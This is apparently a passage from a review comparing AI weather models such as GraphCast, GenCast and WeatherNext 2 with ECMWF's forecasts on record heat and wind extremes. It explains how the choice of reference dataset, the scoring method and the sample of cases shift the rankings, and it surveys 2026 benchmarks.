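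Wessel and colleagues also found that model rankings depended on the reference dataset. Scored against the ECMWF analysis, the two operational AI ensembles they tested were clearly ahead of ECMWF's ensemble. Scored against ERA5, they were ahead on records at 12 UTC, when most land is in daylight, but had worse Brier scores at 00 UTC. In 2020, a version of GenCast trained on and initialized from ERA5 had a clear lead when scored against ERA5 but the worst scores against the analysis.

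This seems to conflict with Van Velthoven and colleagues' finding that WeatherNext 2 was ahead on heat records at every lead time when scored against ERA5. The time of day probably explains most of the difference. Their records are monthly maxima over both test hours, so most fall in the daytime, when WeatherNext 2 was also ahead in the other study. Their coarser grid also smooths out the mountains, where Wessel and colleagues found that the operational AI models lost most of their advantage when scored against ERA5.

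Weather stations are a third reference. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 percent better than that of ECMWF's ensemble at three days and 19 percent better at three and a half days. GenCast's was 7 and 16 percent better. About half of the station records were hotter than every AI ensemble member, while 62 to 63 percent were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble.

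The station results are the best evidence that the AI advantage on heat is not just a product of the reference data. They are not fully independent of that data, because ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis both use station observations. Part of the error also comes from comparing the average over a grid cell with a single thermometer reading.

### Where the disagreements come from

| Disagreement | Main source | Reason |
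|---|---|---|
| HRES or GraphCast ahead on heat records two days ahead in 2020 | Reference data | The ranking reverses while the forecasts and selected cases stay the same |
| HRES or operational GraphCast ahead against ECMWF data in 2020 | Score | One team measured errors on observed records, the other the information in the forecasts on all cases |
| GraphCast ahead at all lead times in 2020, HRES best at short ones in 2022, both by potential CRPS | Reference data and sample | In 2022, all models started from the analysis used to judge them, and the weather was different |
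| WeatherNext 2 better on all cases but worse on observed heat records | Score | Counting only records rewards the system that forecasts them too often |
| WeatherNext 2 ahead or behind on heat records against ERA5 | Sample | The studies differ in the hours and grid cells they include |
| HRES ahead of AI point forecasts on wind records, but most AI ensembles ahead of ECMWF's ensemble at two days | Model type and score | The ensembles are newer systems that forecast a distribution, and their scores include all cases |

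The last row cannot be narrowed further because no study compared point and ensemble versions of the same AI model on the same wind records with the same score.

Wessel and colleagues argue that much of the original result comes from the forecast target, since AI point forecasts estimate a mean and HRES is a single run. This difference explains why AI models forecast fewer records than HRES, but it does not by itself explain why HRES had the lower RMSE. In the earlier example with a mean of 33 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, forecasting the mean gives an MSE of 6.3 on days above 34 °C. A single run from a perfect model does worse, with an MSE of 6.3 + 4 = 10.3, because it has the same average shortfall on those days plus its own random variation.

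### The best case for the original finding

HRES's lower errors on records must have another cause. The reference data are one, but Zhang and colleagues also used the ECMWF analysis to select the records and measure the errors for every model, and HRES still had a lower RMSE on records than the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast even had an advantage in this comparison, because its developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. In the newer comparison for 2022, HRES again did better on observed records with a shared reference.

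The main comparison also gave an advantage to the AI models that start from ERA5. ERA5 at 00 and 12 UTC uses observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for the ECMWF analysis, so these models began with information that no real-time forecast would have.

Selection bias should make errors grow with the record margin, but it should affect an ideal single run as much as an ideal mean. HRES's errors grew much less, which is some evidence of a real difference between the models. The smaller growth could also come from the reference data. If the analysis is regularly colder than ERA5 in certain mountain valleys, some of its largest "records" there reflect a persistent difference between the datasets, which HRES reproduces every day. The shared-reference comparison does not rule this out, because the old records still come from ERA5.

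The finding matters most to people who use AI point forecasts without correction. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data, GraphCast forecast only 22 percent of ERA5's wind records two days ahead, while HRES forecast 43 percent but also produced many more false alarms. Someone who issues a warning only when GraphCast's forecast exceeds the old record would miss most wind records, even if the forecasts contain useful information about them.

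The original finding is therefore well supported for uncorrected point forecasts a few days ahead, when their errors on observed records are measured against ECMWF's own analysis. The evidence for a general ceiling on AI forecasts is much weaker. AI ensembles regularly assigned probability to values beyond the old records, sometimes too much, and they outperformed ECMWF's ensemble on heat at weather stations. For wind and the largest record margins, the available years contain too few events to settle the question.

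### Other benchmarks from 2026

TailWeather, the dataset by Liu and colleagues, scores six systems, including HRES, on how well they detect heatwaves, cold waves and extreme winds. Every system detected temperature extremes better than wind extremes at every lead time. One day ahead, the systems tended to miss temperature extremes and to forecast too many wind extremes. The detection score counts false alarms, so it avoids the main fault of RMSE on observed records. But ERA5 defines the events, which probably helps models trained on it. The ranking for wind also changed when Liu and colleagues compared the forecasts with recorded disasters.

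*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasts reproduce the physical structure of extreme weather, such as the transport of moisture into a storm. It compares six AI models with GFS, the US weather service's physics-based model, on 820 events from 2022 to 2025. The best model depends on the process. For heavy rain, GraphCast best predicted the amount of water vapour, and FengWu, another AI model, best predicted how the vapour moves. For one tropical cyclone, two forecasts differed by no more than 10 percent in the RMSE of each of 15 weather variables, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points out of 100.

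The events in this benchmark come from observed data and were chosen without using any model's forecast, so no developer can influence which cases count. But the scores cover only those events, so false alarms go unscored. The reference for the physical structure is again ERA5.

Case studies don't consistently favour AI or physics-based models. In a conference talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues summarised results from several teams, including those from Extreme Weather Bench, a 2026 benchmark of high-impact events. AI models forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones better than HRES, but their intensity errors were larger than those of physics-based forecasts. They forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave a few months later. Two events from one year are too few to rank the models, and people chose them because the weather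 had turned out to be extreme.
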